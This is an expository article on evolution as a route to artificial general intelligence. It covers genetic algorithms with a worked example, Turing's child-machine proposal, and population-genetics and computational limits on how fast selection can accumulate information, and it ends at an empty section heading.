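# Evolution as a route to artificial general intelligence, and how fast it can go

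## How an evolutionary algorithm works, and three ways of copying evolution

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate answers to a problem, makes altered copies of them, and lets the better candidates leave more copies than the worse ones. Mitchell's 1996 textbook *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* traces the method to several computer scientists who developed it independently in the 1950s and 1960s for engineering problems such as shaping an airfoil. The larger ambition of evolving an intelligence is as old as the electronic computer. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so a computer that copied the process might produce an intelligence too. People have disputed since the 1940s whether it could and, above all, how long it would take.

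Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, not just one, as a chess program does. Definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains, including reasoning and memory, and measures them with tests adapted from human psychometrics. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ widely in ability, schooling and tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or on how to combine the results. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not really general, and that a definition covering only cognitive tasks leaves out physical ones such as locomotion.

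These objections matter to anyone who wants a formal measure. But when the question is whether evolution is a route to AGI, it is hard to avoid using humans as the standard, because people look to evolution for having produced the human mind. The point about locomotion is still important, since animals spent hundreds of millions of years evolving to move and see well, and a definition that ignores those skills leaves out much of what evolution was doing.

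### The loop, step by step

The simplest version of the algorithm, as Mitchell sets it out, runs like this:

1. **Encode.** The programmer decides how to write a candidate down so that a computer can copy and alter it. A string of ones and zeros will do. The program then fills the first population with random strings.
2. **Score.** A fitness function, which is the rule or test for the task, gives every candidate a number.
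3. **Select parents.** The program draws candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. It may draw the same one more than once.
4. **Recombine.** With some probability, typically about 0.7, the program cuts both parents at the same random place and swaps the parts, which gives two offspring. Otherwise the offspring are plain copies. Recombination also goes by the name of crossover.
5. **Mutate.** The program flips each bit of each offspring with a small probability, typically about 0.001.
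6. **Repeat.** The offspring replace the old population, and the program goes back to scoring.

Each pass through the loop is called a generation. A run commonly lasts 50 to 500 generations or more, with a population of 50 to 1,000.

Scoring the candidates takes most of the thought and often most of the running time. *Trends in Evolutionary Robotics* (Meeden and Kumar, 1998) describes an experiment by Floreano and Mondada that shows why. Each candidate was a set of connection strengths for a small neural network that steered a robot 55 millimetres across. The fitness function rewarded speed and keeping clear of the walls, and the robot scored zero while it was at the battery charger. But a full battery lasted only 50 time steps and a trial could last 150, so a robot that recharged had more time to collect points. The evolved controllers drove at nearly full speed until the battery fell to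 about a third, then headed for the charger. Evolving them took ten days of continuous running, at about three quarters of an hour per generation, because each candidate had to drive a real robot before it could be scored.

### Four strings over two generations

Mitchell gives a toy example with a population of four eight-bit strings, A to D, each scored by its number of ones. The starting scores average 3. Under the usual selection rule, the expected number of times a string becomes a parent is its score divided by the average. That is 2 for string B, which has six ones, 1 for D, two thirds for A and one third for C.

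In Mitchell's round, B is randomly paired with D and then with C. A scores better than C but happens not to be drawn. B and D cross over after the first bit, while B and C pass on copies without crossing over. Two mutations follow. Mitchell stops there, but the last four rows of the table show how a second round could go, with F randomly paired with E and then with H. E and F cross over after the fourth bit. F and H are identical, so crossing them would change nothing.

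| Generation | String | Score | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A: 00000110 | 2 | random |
| Start | B: 11101110 | 6 | random |
| Start | C: 00100000 | 1 | random |
| Start | D: 00110100 | 3 | random |
| First | E: 10110000 | 3 | first bit of B, rest of D, then sixth bit flipped |
| First | F: 01101110 | 5 | first bit of D, rest of B |
| First | G: 00100000 | 1 | copy of C |
| First | H: 01101110 | 5 | copy of B, then first bit flipped |
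| Second | I: 10111110 | 6 | first half of E, second half of F |
| Second | J: 01100000 | 2 | first half of F, second half of E |
| Second | K: 01101111 | 6 | copy of F, then last bit flipped |
| Second | L: 01101110 | 5 | copy of H |

The average fitness rises from 3 to 3.5 to 4.75, even though the first round loses the best string in the population. Many practical versions of the algorithm prevent this loss by copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation. Both mutations in the first round are harmful, and the one in the second round helps. Three mutations in two rounds is a high number. At a rate of 0.001 per bit, a population of 32 bits would have one mutation about every 31 generations.

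The algorithm is now close to a solution. If strings I and K cross over after the first bit, one of the offspring is 11101111, which has seven ones.

There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a computer could try them all. An evolutionary algorithm is useful when there are too many possibilities to try. A protein 100 amino acids long, with 20 possibilities at each position, has about 10^130 possible sequences, and the algorithm can test only a tiny fraction of them.

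### What each operator contributes

Meeden and Kumar go through what happens when one or more of the operators is missing, and the toy example bears them out.

Selection alone creates no new strings. It tends to fill the population with copies of the best starting string, here B, and the search then can't improve on B's six ones. Mutation alone is a random walk that doesn't favour better strings, so scores drift around four, the average if each bit were set by a coin toss.

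Selection and recombination without mutation do better, but tend to settle on an answer that is good but not the best. In the table, none of the four starting strings has a one in the last position, so cutting and swapping cannot put one there, and the best string the population could reach without mutation is 11111110. Flipping the last bit in K removes that limit.

An evolutionary search can work with only selection and mutation, and several early methods used nothing else. Without recombination, though, each line of descent has to collect its improvements one after another. Recombination lets a single offspring take good parts from two lines at once. Offspring I, for example, joins the three ones in the first half of E to the three in the second half of F. How much this helps depends on whether good parts stay good when combined with different ones, which is always true when fitness is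 the number of ones but may well not be true for parts of a computer program.

### Fitness landscapes and gradient descent

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the standard picture of this kind of search in 1932. Every possible candidate is a place on a map, the height of the ground is its score, and neighbours are one mutation apart. Biologists and computer scientists call this a fitness landscape. In the toy example, each string has eight neighbours, and the ground rises steadily from every side to a single summit at 11111111. Selection moves a population uphill, while mutation and recombination move it around the map.

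A local peak is higher than all its neighbours but lower than some other peak. Suppose the score is still the number of ones, except that the all-zero string scores 20. The string 11111111, which scores 8, is then a local peak, because flipping any one bit lowers the score and the highest peak is eight flips away. A simple hill climber, which tests all the neighbours, moves to the best one and stops when none is better, would end on the local peak from 247 of the 256 starting points.

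*Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape* (Skipper and Dietrich, 2012) reviews the old argument over how often real landscapes are like this. Wright thought that genes which help in one combination tend to do harm in another. He estimated that there were about 10^1000 possible gene combinations and about 10^800 separate peaks, so a population would normally get stuck on the nearest peak. R. A. Fisher answered that the number of stable peaks falls as the number of dimensions grows. He thought the surface was more like one peak with ridges running up it, and that mutation and selection were enough to climb it. Much later, Sergey Gavrilets argued for a surface with no peaks or valleys, only holes where genes are incompatible, though his argument assumes that fitnesses are random and either 0 or 1. Mitchell adds that natural landscapes also change, since an organism's fitness depends on the other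 organisms around it. None of this settles what the landscape of possible minds looks like, but its shape matters for a blind search, because a search that would keep climbing on Fisher's surface could stall early on Wright's.

Gradient descent is another way of moving over a landscape, and the usual way to train a neural network. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, or weight. The weights are the network's parameters. The picture is now upside down: height stands for error, and the aim is to reach low ground. Instead of trying a random change to see what happens, the computer uses calculus to work out the slope, that is, how fast the error would change with each weight. It then moves every weight a little way downhill:

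new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If a single weight *w* has error (*w* − 3)², then at *w* = 0 the error is 9 and the slope is −6. A step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6, and the error falls to 5.76. In a large network, back-propagation finds the slopes for all the weights together, so one step can improve millions of them. This works only if the error varies smoothly with the weights and the formula connecting them is known. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score, so it can also change things that have no slope, such as a line of code or the number of units in a network. Gradient descent can also get stuck where the error is lower than at any nearby point but not the lowest possible. In 1998, Meeden and Kumar expected evolutionary search to be better at avoiding such traps.

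### Three proposals that share a name

"Copying evolution" can mean at least three things when people propose it as a route to AGI. They all share a premise, which Moravec (1976) stated in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*: if something has evolved naturally, then designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly hard. The proposals otherwise have little in common, and evidence about one often has no bearing on another. For example, if random changes to a program almost never improve it, that counts against a plan that relies on random changes, but not against a plan to engineer a robot with the abilities of a lizard.

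The most literal proposal is blind evolution, which runs the loop in a computer until intelligence appears, making changes without regard to whether they are likely to help. People supply the starting material, the surroundings and usually the fitness function, and then don't intervene. This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand intelligence first. Mitchell reports that many AI researchers had come to think the rules of intelligence were too complex to write by hand, and hoped that it would emerge from much simpler ones. A stricter version has no fitness function. Floreano and Mondada suggested selecting whichever of their robot's individuals live longer, which is closer to what nature does.

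Guided evolution keeps the variation and the selection, but a designer or a program chooses changes that it expects to help. In the toy example, a random flip to string B has a two in eight chance of being an improvement. Someone who can see that the score counts ones will flip the fourth and eighth bits and finish in two moves. Alan Turing (1950) called the survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages" and hoped that an experimenter, who could trace a weakness to its cause and think of a suitable change, would be quicker. He was describing the gain from guiding evolution, so his remark doesn't support the idea of running blind evolution on a faster machine.

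The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed that engineers follow the order in which animal minds evolved but build each stage themselves, going from something like a lizard to a mouse and then a monkey. This approach uses evolution as a guide to the order of the stages and the distances between them, and needs no population or random mutation. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) wrote that this was happening at ten million times the original speed. He based that figure on a comparison between the growth of computer memory and the growth of animal nervous systems, not on the speed of an evolutionary algorithm. He did expect increasingly powerful machines to take over more of the design search, so engineers following his approach could still use guided evolution to get from one stage to the next.

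## Turing's child machine and his remark on the survival of the fittest

Turing remarked on the survival of the fittest near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper better known for the Turing test. The remark takes up a few lines of an argument about how to teach a machine, which he had begun in a 1948 report where evolution had a different role.

### Three kinds of search in 1948

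Turing wrote the report, *Intelligent Machinery*, in the summer of 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He argued that solving a problem that requires initiative amounts to finding the right program for a machine. Each program corresponds to a whole number, so finding one is a search through the numbers. He also named three kinds of search, which Sterrett, in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, distinguishes by who or what does the searching. Brains carry out intellectual search. Natural selection carries out "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. The human community as a whole carries out cultural search, in which each person spends some twenty years absorbing other people's techniques and may then add a few discoveries.

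Turing thought the success of evolutionary search in nature gave some support to his idea that intellectual activity is mainly search. He was not proposing to repeat that search in a machine.

Another passage in the report suggests why he might not have wanted to. If a wolf acquired a human cortex by mutation, Turing wrote, there is little reason to think it would have any selective advantage, because nobody would organise the cortex by teaching the wolf. If the mutation spread through a small community of wolves that could already speak, they could pass information down the generations, and the cortex might then be an advantage. He called this speculative. If he was right, selection favours a better brain only where there is already something to learn and someone to learn it from, so anyone hoping to evolve intelligence in a computer would have to supply a culture as well as mutations.

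He also thought that heredity supplies rather little of the finished mind. In the report he described an infant's cortex as an "unorganised machine", with largely random connections that training organises. He thought that producing such a cortex would not take a very complex system of genes.

### From sixty programmers to one child machine

In the 1950 paper, Turing thought the difficulty in getting a computer to play the imitation game well would be writing the program. Playing well meant that an interrogator asking typed questions would often fail to tell the computer from a person, and he expected computers to reach that level in about fifty years. He thought the machine would need no more than about 10^9 bits of storage, half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He didn't expect speed to be an obstacle, since the parts of existing machines that corresponded to nerve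 cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, 10^9 digits would take a million days of work. Fifty years is about 18,000 days, so 55 people could do it without a day off, and sixty could do it with about a month off each year. Turing said sixty, provided that "nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He wrote of them working through "the fifty years", which suggests that he already had the date and was working out how many people he needed. Muehlenbein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, instead takes the fifty-year forecast to come from this sum, but he is right on the main point, that Turing thought programming a mind by hand was possible and only too slow.

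Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and that programmers would have to write only the first. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

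Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. Later researchers would describe this process as an inner loop, in which one machine learns from its teacher, and an outer loop, in which somebody changes the design of the learner. Turing compared the outer loop to evolution, and his three identifications also match parts of the algorithm described earlier.

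| Natural evolution | Turing's child machine | Evolutionary algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine | Encoded candidate |
| Mutations | Changes to that structure | Flipped bits |
| Natural selection | Judgment of the experimenter | Fitness function and choice of parents |

Turing's proposal has no recombination and no population. His experimenter tries one design after another, which is closer to hill climbing than to Mitchell's algorithm.

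Turing gave no estimate of how many child machines the experimenter would have to try. The number matters a good deal if each machine needs a child's education. Even if a year of teaching were enough to judge a design, an experimenter working alone could test only fifty designs in fifty years. Faster hardware would speed this up very little as long as the teacher was a person.

### Why an experimenter should be faster than evolution

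Turing nevertheless hoped that the process would be "more expeditious than evolution", and he gave two reasons.

"The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages," Turing wrote, and an experimenter should be able to speed it up by using intelligence. He didn't explain why survival is slow. Luck decides many deaths, and an animal that is slightly better at finding food may still drown young, so a small advantage shows up only in the averages over many animals and generations. An experimenter can give two child machines the same lessons and the same hundred questions, and see that one answered 90 correctly and the other 70.

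The other, which Turing called "equally important", is that the experimenter doesn't have to rely on random mutations. Someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. Suppose a child machine loses track of long sentences, and the experimenter finds that its store for recent words holds only five. The obvious change is to enlarge the store.

An experimenter can have either advantage without the other. A pigeon breeder judges the birds with some skill but has to wait for chance to produce a new kind of feather. A programmer can have a language model propose changes to a program and use an automatic test to judge them.

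Each advantage has a weakness. Better judgment helps only if the experimenter is measuring the right thing. Sterrett points out that Turing's experimenter selects for the ability to learn, whereas nature selects for survival value, and a machine that does well in its first lessons may not become the best adult. Choosing the right change depends on understanding the machine, but Turing wrote that a teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. He thought this would apply most to the later education of a machine whose design was already well tested. Faults should therefore become harder to trace as the machines progress from simple early versions toward an adult mind.

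A year later, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing proposed that a competent schoolmaster should educate the machine without any detailed knowledge of its inner workings (quoted in Proudfoot's *Child machines*). Somebody other than the teacher would then have to diagnose the machine's faults.

Turing had no experimental evidence for either advantage. He wrote that one "may hope" for a faster process and that the experimenter "should" be able to speed it up, but he did not estimate by how much.

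### Rewards, punishments and "Casabianca"

Turing had some experience of the inner loop, and it was discouraging. His 1948 report describes a machine that learns only from signals he called pleasure and pain. Its table of instructions starts out largely incomplete. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it picks one of two alternatives at random and marks the choice as tentative. A pleasure signal makes the tentative choices permanent, while a pain signal erases them, so the machine picks at random again next time. The machine thus learns by blind variation and selection within its own lifetime.

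No suitable computer was available, so Turing ran the machine by hand on paper. After adding an external memory, he trained it to become a universal machine, one that can run any program. But Proudfoot reports that Turing found the work disappointing. The machine learned so slowly that it needed "a great deal of teaching", and he thought his method too unlike the teaching of a child to count as a real success. Copeland, who edited and introduced Turing's 1950 paper for *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks the paper probably refers to this experiment.

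In 1950 Turing argued that teaching only by rewards and punishments is slow because the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. His example was "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. He said that a child who had to discover the text through Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would be very sore by the end.

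By a rough calculation, the child would receive about 1,000 blows while learning the poem. Suppose the child knows about 1,000 words and the poem has 200. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so each word takes about ten answers, since 2^10 is 1,024. The whole poem takes about 2,000 answers, and with well-chosen questions about half of them are blows. Reading the poem aloud to the child would convey the same information in a couple of minutes.

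Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in some language. The machine would still need rewards and punishments to learn to obey, but far fewer of them. He applied this argument only to teaching, but an animal's survival or death carries similarly little information, and the same kind of counting shows a limit on how fast natural selection can gather information.

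### In defence of random search

Turing argued that an experimenter need not depend on random mutation, but he then recommended building a random element into the learning machine. He gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One method is to try 51, then 52, and so on. The other is to pick numbers at random, which avoids keeping a record of the numbers already tried but may mean trying the same one twice.

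The puzzle is a poor example of the benefits of randomness. Its only answer is 81, which the systematic method reaches on its 31st try, while random picking takes about 150 tries on average. Turing's case was about searches with many answers, where repeats matter less and the systematic method may have to work through an enormous stretch with no answers in it. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are good, random picking finds one in about 100 tries on average, wherever they lie, while going through the list in order takes 9,901 tries if all the good ones are at the end.

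Turing thought that learning was a search of this kind, since a very large number of behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher. He added that evolution must also use the random method, because nothing could keep track of all the combinations of genes already tried.

Turing included both random variation and selection in his plan. He wanted the machine to use randomness when searching for behaviour that pleases the teacher, and he proposed to find a good child machine by trying variants and judging them. But he doubted the speed of a process in which variants are judged by survival and changes arise by chance, so he wanted the experimenter to be free to choose better changes. He didn't discuss running natural selection inside a computer, so we can't tell from this passage whether he thought that would work.

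### How scholars have read the passage

Researchers in evolutionary computing have claimed Turing as a forerunner. Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1999), in *Genetic Programming*, presented the breeding of computer programs by an evolutionary algorithm as "Turing's third way" to machine intelligence. Sterrett disagrees about the 1948 report. She takes "genetical or evolutionary search" as a literal description of what happens in nature, and finds the analogy with machine building only in the 1950 paper. As part of her case, she notes that the International Congress of Genetics met in July 1948 for the first time since 1939, and that Turing completed his draft some time after 8 July. This shows that combinations of genes were being discussed that summer, but not that Turing was following the discussion. His wording is better evidence for her reading, because he wrote of genes and survival value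 and said nothing at that point about breeding programs.

The claim is stronger for 1950, when Turing did propose varying machines and keeping the better ones. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming classifies the proposal as interactive evolution, in which a person does the scoring. That label fits Turing's point about judgment but leaves out directed mutation, which he called equally important. Proudfoot says that the researcher's main task is to give the machine suitable experiences, and that this is the process Turing hoped would be faster than evolution. Teaching is certainly part of that process, but Turing expressed this hope straight after the three identifications, which are about changing the machine's structure from one attempt to the next.

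Most of the people Turing influenced directly took up his idea of teaching a machine. Anthony Oettinger's "shopping programme", which ran on a Cambridge computer in 1951, simulated a small child sent on errands. It learned which shops stocked which goods and afterwards went straight to the right one. Oettinger called it a child machine, but it involved no search for a better learner. Turing's 1948 report could have had little wider influence at the time because, according to Teuscher (2002), it was dismissed as a "schoolboy essay" and stayed unpublished until 1968, fourteen years after his death. Teuscher later built the random networks the report described and trained them with evolutionary algorithms.

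## How fast natural selection can gather information

Turing called survival a slow way to measure advantages but didn't estimate how slow. Several estimates from statistics and population genetics differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about sex, population size and how genes combine.

### Counting survivors

Take two types of animal, one that survives to breed with probability 0.500 and one with probability 0.505, a relative advantage of one per cent. A biologist who follows *n* animals of each type will see a difference of about 0.005 in the survival rates, blurred by chance. The standard error of that difference is

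√(0.500 × 0.500/n + 0.505 × 0.495/n) ≈ √(0.5/n)

At the usual 95% level, a difference is statistically significant when it reaches 1.96 standard errors. That requires *n* = 1.96² × 0.5/0.005², or about 77,000 animals of each type. Even with that many, the biologist would miss the difference about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the biologist needs about 157,000 of each.

An animal gives only one yes-or-no result, by surviving or dying, whereas a child machine can answer 77,000 questions in a row. Turing's experimenter could therefore detect the same small difference with two machines instead of 154,000 animals, but would still need at least as many yes-or-no results. The saving is large if a candidate takes many resources to build and few to question.

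However, a type with a one per cent advantage tends to spread whether or not a significance test could detect the advantage. The noise still hinders selection, because it wipes out most good mutations while they are rare.

### One mutation in a population of a million

A new mutation starts in a single individual. If it gives a small relative advantage *s*, and the population is large and steady in size, its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2*s*. For *s* = 0.01 that is 2%, so on average the mutation has to arise 50 times before it spreads to everyone. The other 49 times, its few early carriers die or fail to breed through bad luck. Selection still greatly improves the mutation's chances. In a population with a million copies of the gene, a mutation with no advantage would have only a one in a million chance of spreading to everyone.

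A mutation that gets through the early danger spreads along a smooth curve. *Natural selection and gene substitution* shows that one equation describes the rise reasonably well under a variety of assumptions about population growth:

dp/dt = sp(1 − p)

Here *p* is the proportion of the population that carries the mutation. Integrating from one carrier (*p* = 1/*N*) to all but one (*p* = 1 − 1/*N*) gives a spreading time of about (2/*s*) ln *N* generations. With *s* = 0.01 and *N* = 1,000,000, this is 200 × 13.8, or about 2,760 generations, which is about 55,000 years in a species with 20-year generations. A mutation with a ten per cent advantage would spread in a tenth of the time.

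Many mutations can spread at once, so these figures do not limit the speed of evolution as a whole. Geneticists have estimated the overall limit by counting deaths, and later by counting bits of information.

### Haldane's deaths and Kimura's bits

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane wanted to know whether selection could work fast enough to account for the known facts of evolution. *Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015) opens its review of the problem with this question. In 1957 Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes to replace one gene with another.

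The calculation is easiest for organisms with one copy of each gene. When the new gene has frequency *p*, carriers of the old gene make up a fraction 1 − *p* of the population. They have an extra risk *s* of dying, so selection kills a fraction *s*(1 − *p*) of the population in each generation. Over the whole replacement, these deaths add up to −ln *p*₀ times the population, where *p*₀ is the new gene's starting frequency. The total doesn't depend on *s* because weaker selection kills fewer in each generation but takes proportionately longer. For a gene that starts at one in a million, the total is 13.8 times the population.

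In organisms with two copies of each gene, replacing one gene can require many more deaths from selection, because a recessive gene has almost no effect while it is rare. Haldane took a total of 30 times the population size as typical. If a species can withstand losing an extra 10% of each generation this way, it can replace one gene every 300 generations. At that pace, a lineage with 20-year generations would replace only about 1,000 genes in six million years, roughly the time since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

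Haldane assumed that a change in the surroundings had made a common gene a handicap, and that the deaths due to different genes add up. The geneticist Joseph Felsenstein argued that the change in the surroundings causes these deaths. A favourable mutation causes no extra deaths when nothing has changed, and a species that can't withstand the deaths from a change dies out instead of evolving more slowly. The zoologist P. J. Darlington compared six hypothetical cases and concluded that Haldane had overestimated the deaths required, though he still thought there were enough to leave most species imperfectly adapted. The deaths also need not add up. If the animals with the fewest good genes are the ones that die, each death removes many bad genes at once.

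In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961) converted this cost into bits. He measured information by how improbable a result would be without selection. A gene that gives no advantage and starts at frequency *p*₀ has a probability *p*₀ of taking over by chance, so if selection makes the takeover certain, the gain is −log₂ *p*₀ bits. For a gene that starts at one in a million, the gain is 20 bits at a cost of 13.8. The ratio is 1.44 bits per unit of cost for any starting frequency.

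Kimura put the genetic load that selection imposes on a population at 0.199 per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 10^8 bits, or 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. He derived the 0.199 from a theoretical principle that evolution keeps this load as low as possible, not from counts of deaths in the wild. His calculation also treats each successful replacement as certain, which matters more than the source of the 0.199.

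### Sex and population size

The physicist David MacKay derived a much higher limit in 1999. In his model, each individual has *G* genes that are either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles by breeding, and then the fitter half survives.

Without sex, a genotype can at most double its share of the population in one generation. A doubling is worth one bit, so the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits, where *G* is the number of genes. In a random population, the number of good genes has a standard deviation of √*G*/2. The fitter half, which survives, averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the whole generation, or about 0.4√*G* more good genes. Mating reshuffles the genes and restores the spread, so the next generation can make a similar gain. With 10,000 genes, the gain is about 40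 good genes per generation, though progress slows as bad genes become scarce.

The result depends on each good gene helping equally, whatever the other genes are. If genes help only in certain combinations, as Sewall Wright believed, mating breaks up the combinations that made the parents fit. MacKay's model also ranks individuals perfectly, so luck plays no part in who survives. Even with these caveats, sex clearly makes a one-bit limit unreliable as a general rule. The essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* used such a limit to argue that the meaningful part of human DNA fits into 25 megabytes. An addendum reported that a simple simulation of a sexual population did not support this.

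Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound that does not require fitness to be additive:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

*N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how unequal individuals' chances of reproducing are. It is the average of *w* log₂ *w*, where *w* is an individual's fitness relative to the population average.

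This limit can be *N* times higher than Kimura's. Making a gene variant certain to spread through a population takes very strong selection, much of which affects only the path the population takes to that result. Weak selection on many genes only shifts the odds for each, but it gains far more information for the same total amount of selection. For example, Hledík and colleagues calculate that a human-like population of 10,000 with *k* = 2 and *C* = 0.03 could gain at most 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. They think such a gain is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier progress.

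The bound divided by *N* is more informative for anyone evolving programs on a computer, because testing each candidate takes compute. If the search breeds from the better half of the population, *C* is exactly 1, so it can gain at most one bit per candidate tested, or two if each offspring has two selected parents. A larger population reduces the number of generations but doesn't raise this limit.

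### Chaitin's mutating program

These limits concern selection among mutations that have already occurred. In *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin studied how many mutations it takes to find improvements.

Chaitin's organism is a computer program that prints a whole number, and larger numbers mean higher fitness. Only one organism exists at a time, and a mutant replaces it if the mutant is fitter. The goal is roughly the largest number that any program of *N* bits can name, and reaching it takes about *N* bits of information. Chaitin compared three ways of reaching it. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) describes the time for blind cumulative evolution as between quadratic and cubic in *N*. The table omits constant factors, and its figure for blind mutation is an upper limit.

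| Method | Mutations tried | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, starting afresh each time | 2^N | about 10^30 |
| Blind mutation, keeping each improvement | between N² and N³ | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Mutations chosen and ordered by a designer | N | 100 |

The proof treats the organism as an estimate of an unknown binary fraction. Mutation number 1 adds a half to the estimate, number 2 adds a quarter, and so on. If the new estimate is too high, the program never finishes and the mutation fails. A designer who tries the mutations in order settles one binary digit with each. When mutations are random, number *k* turns up about once in every *k* tries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and mutations that come out of turn do no harm. Getting numbers 1 to 100 in order therefore takes about 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 tries.

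The designer needs only 100, which somewhat supports Turing's hope that an experimenter could beat random mutation. But another sequence of random mutations may reach the goal sooner, and Chaitin did not prove that random mutation can never be as fast as design.

The model is too idealized to measure real evolution, and Chaitin called the theory at best a sketch. Comparing two organisms requires an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever finish, which no computer can do in general. The mutations are also very powerful, since each can be any program that rewrites the whole organism, with shorter programs more likely. In an earlier version, Chaitin used mutations that changed only a few neighbouring bits, and he could not prove that it was faster than exhaustive search.

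Later work answers a few of these objections. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) describes an extension to programs with limited running time, which reach *n* bits after about *n*²(log *n*)² mutations. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) found that, in synthetic and small biological examples, mutations favouring simple patterns reached the target faster than uniformly random ones. The speed of blind search evidently depends a great deal on which mutations are likely.

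### Behaviour that cannot evolve in feasible time

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which mechanisms can evolve with realistic populations in realistic times. In his theory, an organism responds to situations according to a function, which mutations alter. An ideal function gives the best response to every situation. Selection depends only on the organism's average performance over many experiences, not on which responses were wrong. A class of functions is evolvable if the population size and the numbers of experiences and generations needed grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

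If every combination of signals is equally common, one evolvable class consists of rules that require a response only when certain signals are all present. Adding a missing signal to the rule or dropping a needless one can improve the average score, so selection can improve the rule step by step.

Parity functions are not evolvable. In a parity function, the right response depends on whether an odd number of signals from a particular set are present. With 100 possible signals there are about 10^30 sets, and every wrong set gives the right response in exactly half of all situations, so every set except the right one has the same fitness. Yet a learner who sees the correct answer for each situation can usually find the set by algebra from little more than 100 examples. A fitness score omits these individual answers, which can make an otherwise impossible problem easy.

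Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner can master by asking how well its guesses correlate with the right answers, as *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains. His *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) reviews the consequences. Under right-or-wrong scoring, no evolutionary mechanism of this kind can handle all weighted votes of the inputs if situations may occur with any frequencies. A single simple unit of a neural network computes a weighted vote. But rules that require every signal in a given set do become evolvable under any frequencies if the score reflects the size of an error. Better measurement, the first of Turing's two advantages, can therefore make new behaviour evolvable as well as save time.

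The theory doesn't establish whether intelligence belongs to an evolvable class. The negative results also don't apply to what an animal learns in its lifetime. Evolution could produce a brain that learns from examples, and that brain could then work out parity functions that selection could never have built in directly.

### Lenski's bacteria and the missing first step

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor, and his laboratory has kept them evolving since. The bacteria live on a little glucose. Their broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that one population had evolved the ability to do so by 31,500 generations, after about 15 years.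 According to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, it was still the only population that could use citrate this way after 30 years.

Each population had gone through billions of mutations by then. The genome has about 4.6 million letters, each of which can change to any of three others, so a billion mutations would cover every single-letter change about 70 times on average. Either the change was of an exceptionally rare kind, or it was an ordinary change that worked only in combination with earlier mutations.

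To find out, Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from frozen samples of the successful population. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve the ability again. At least one preparatory mutation had therefore appeared by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before the ability did. A further mutation then improved the initially weak use of citrate, and the population expanded at around 33,000 generations.

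This is strong evidence that an innovation can be slow to evolve when it needs several mutations and the early ones bring no immediate benefit related to it. It is weaker evidence about the speed of evolution in general, because the experiment did not select for citrate use alone. The bacteria could also gain by growing better on glucose, and Leon and colleagues conclude that a lineage had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until that competition had subsided.

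### Parallel trials and the evolution of evolvability

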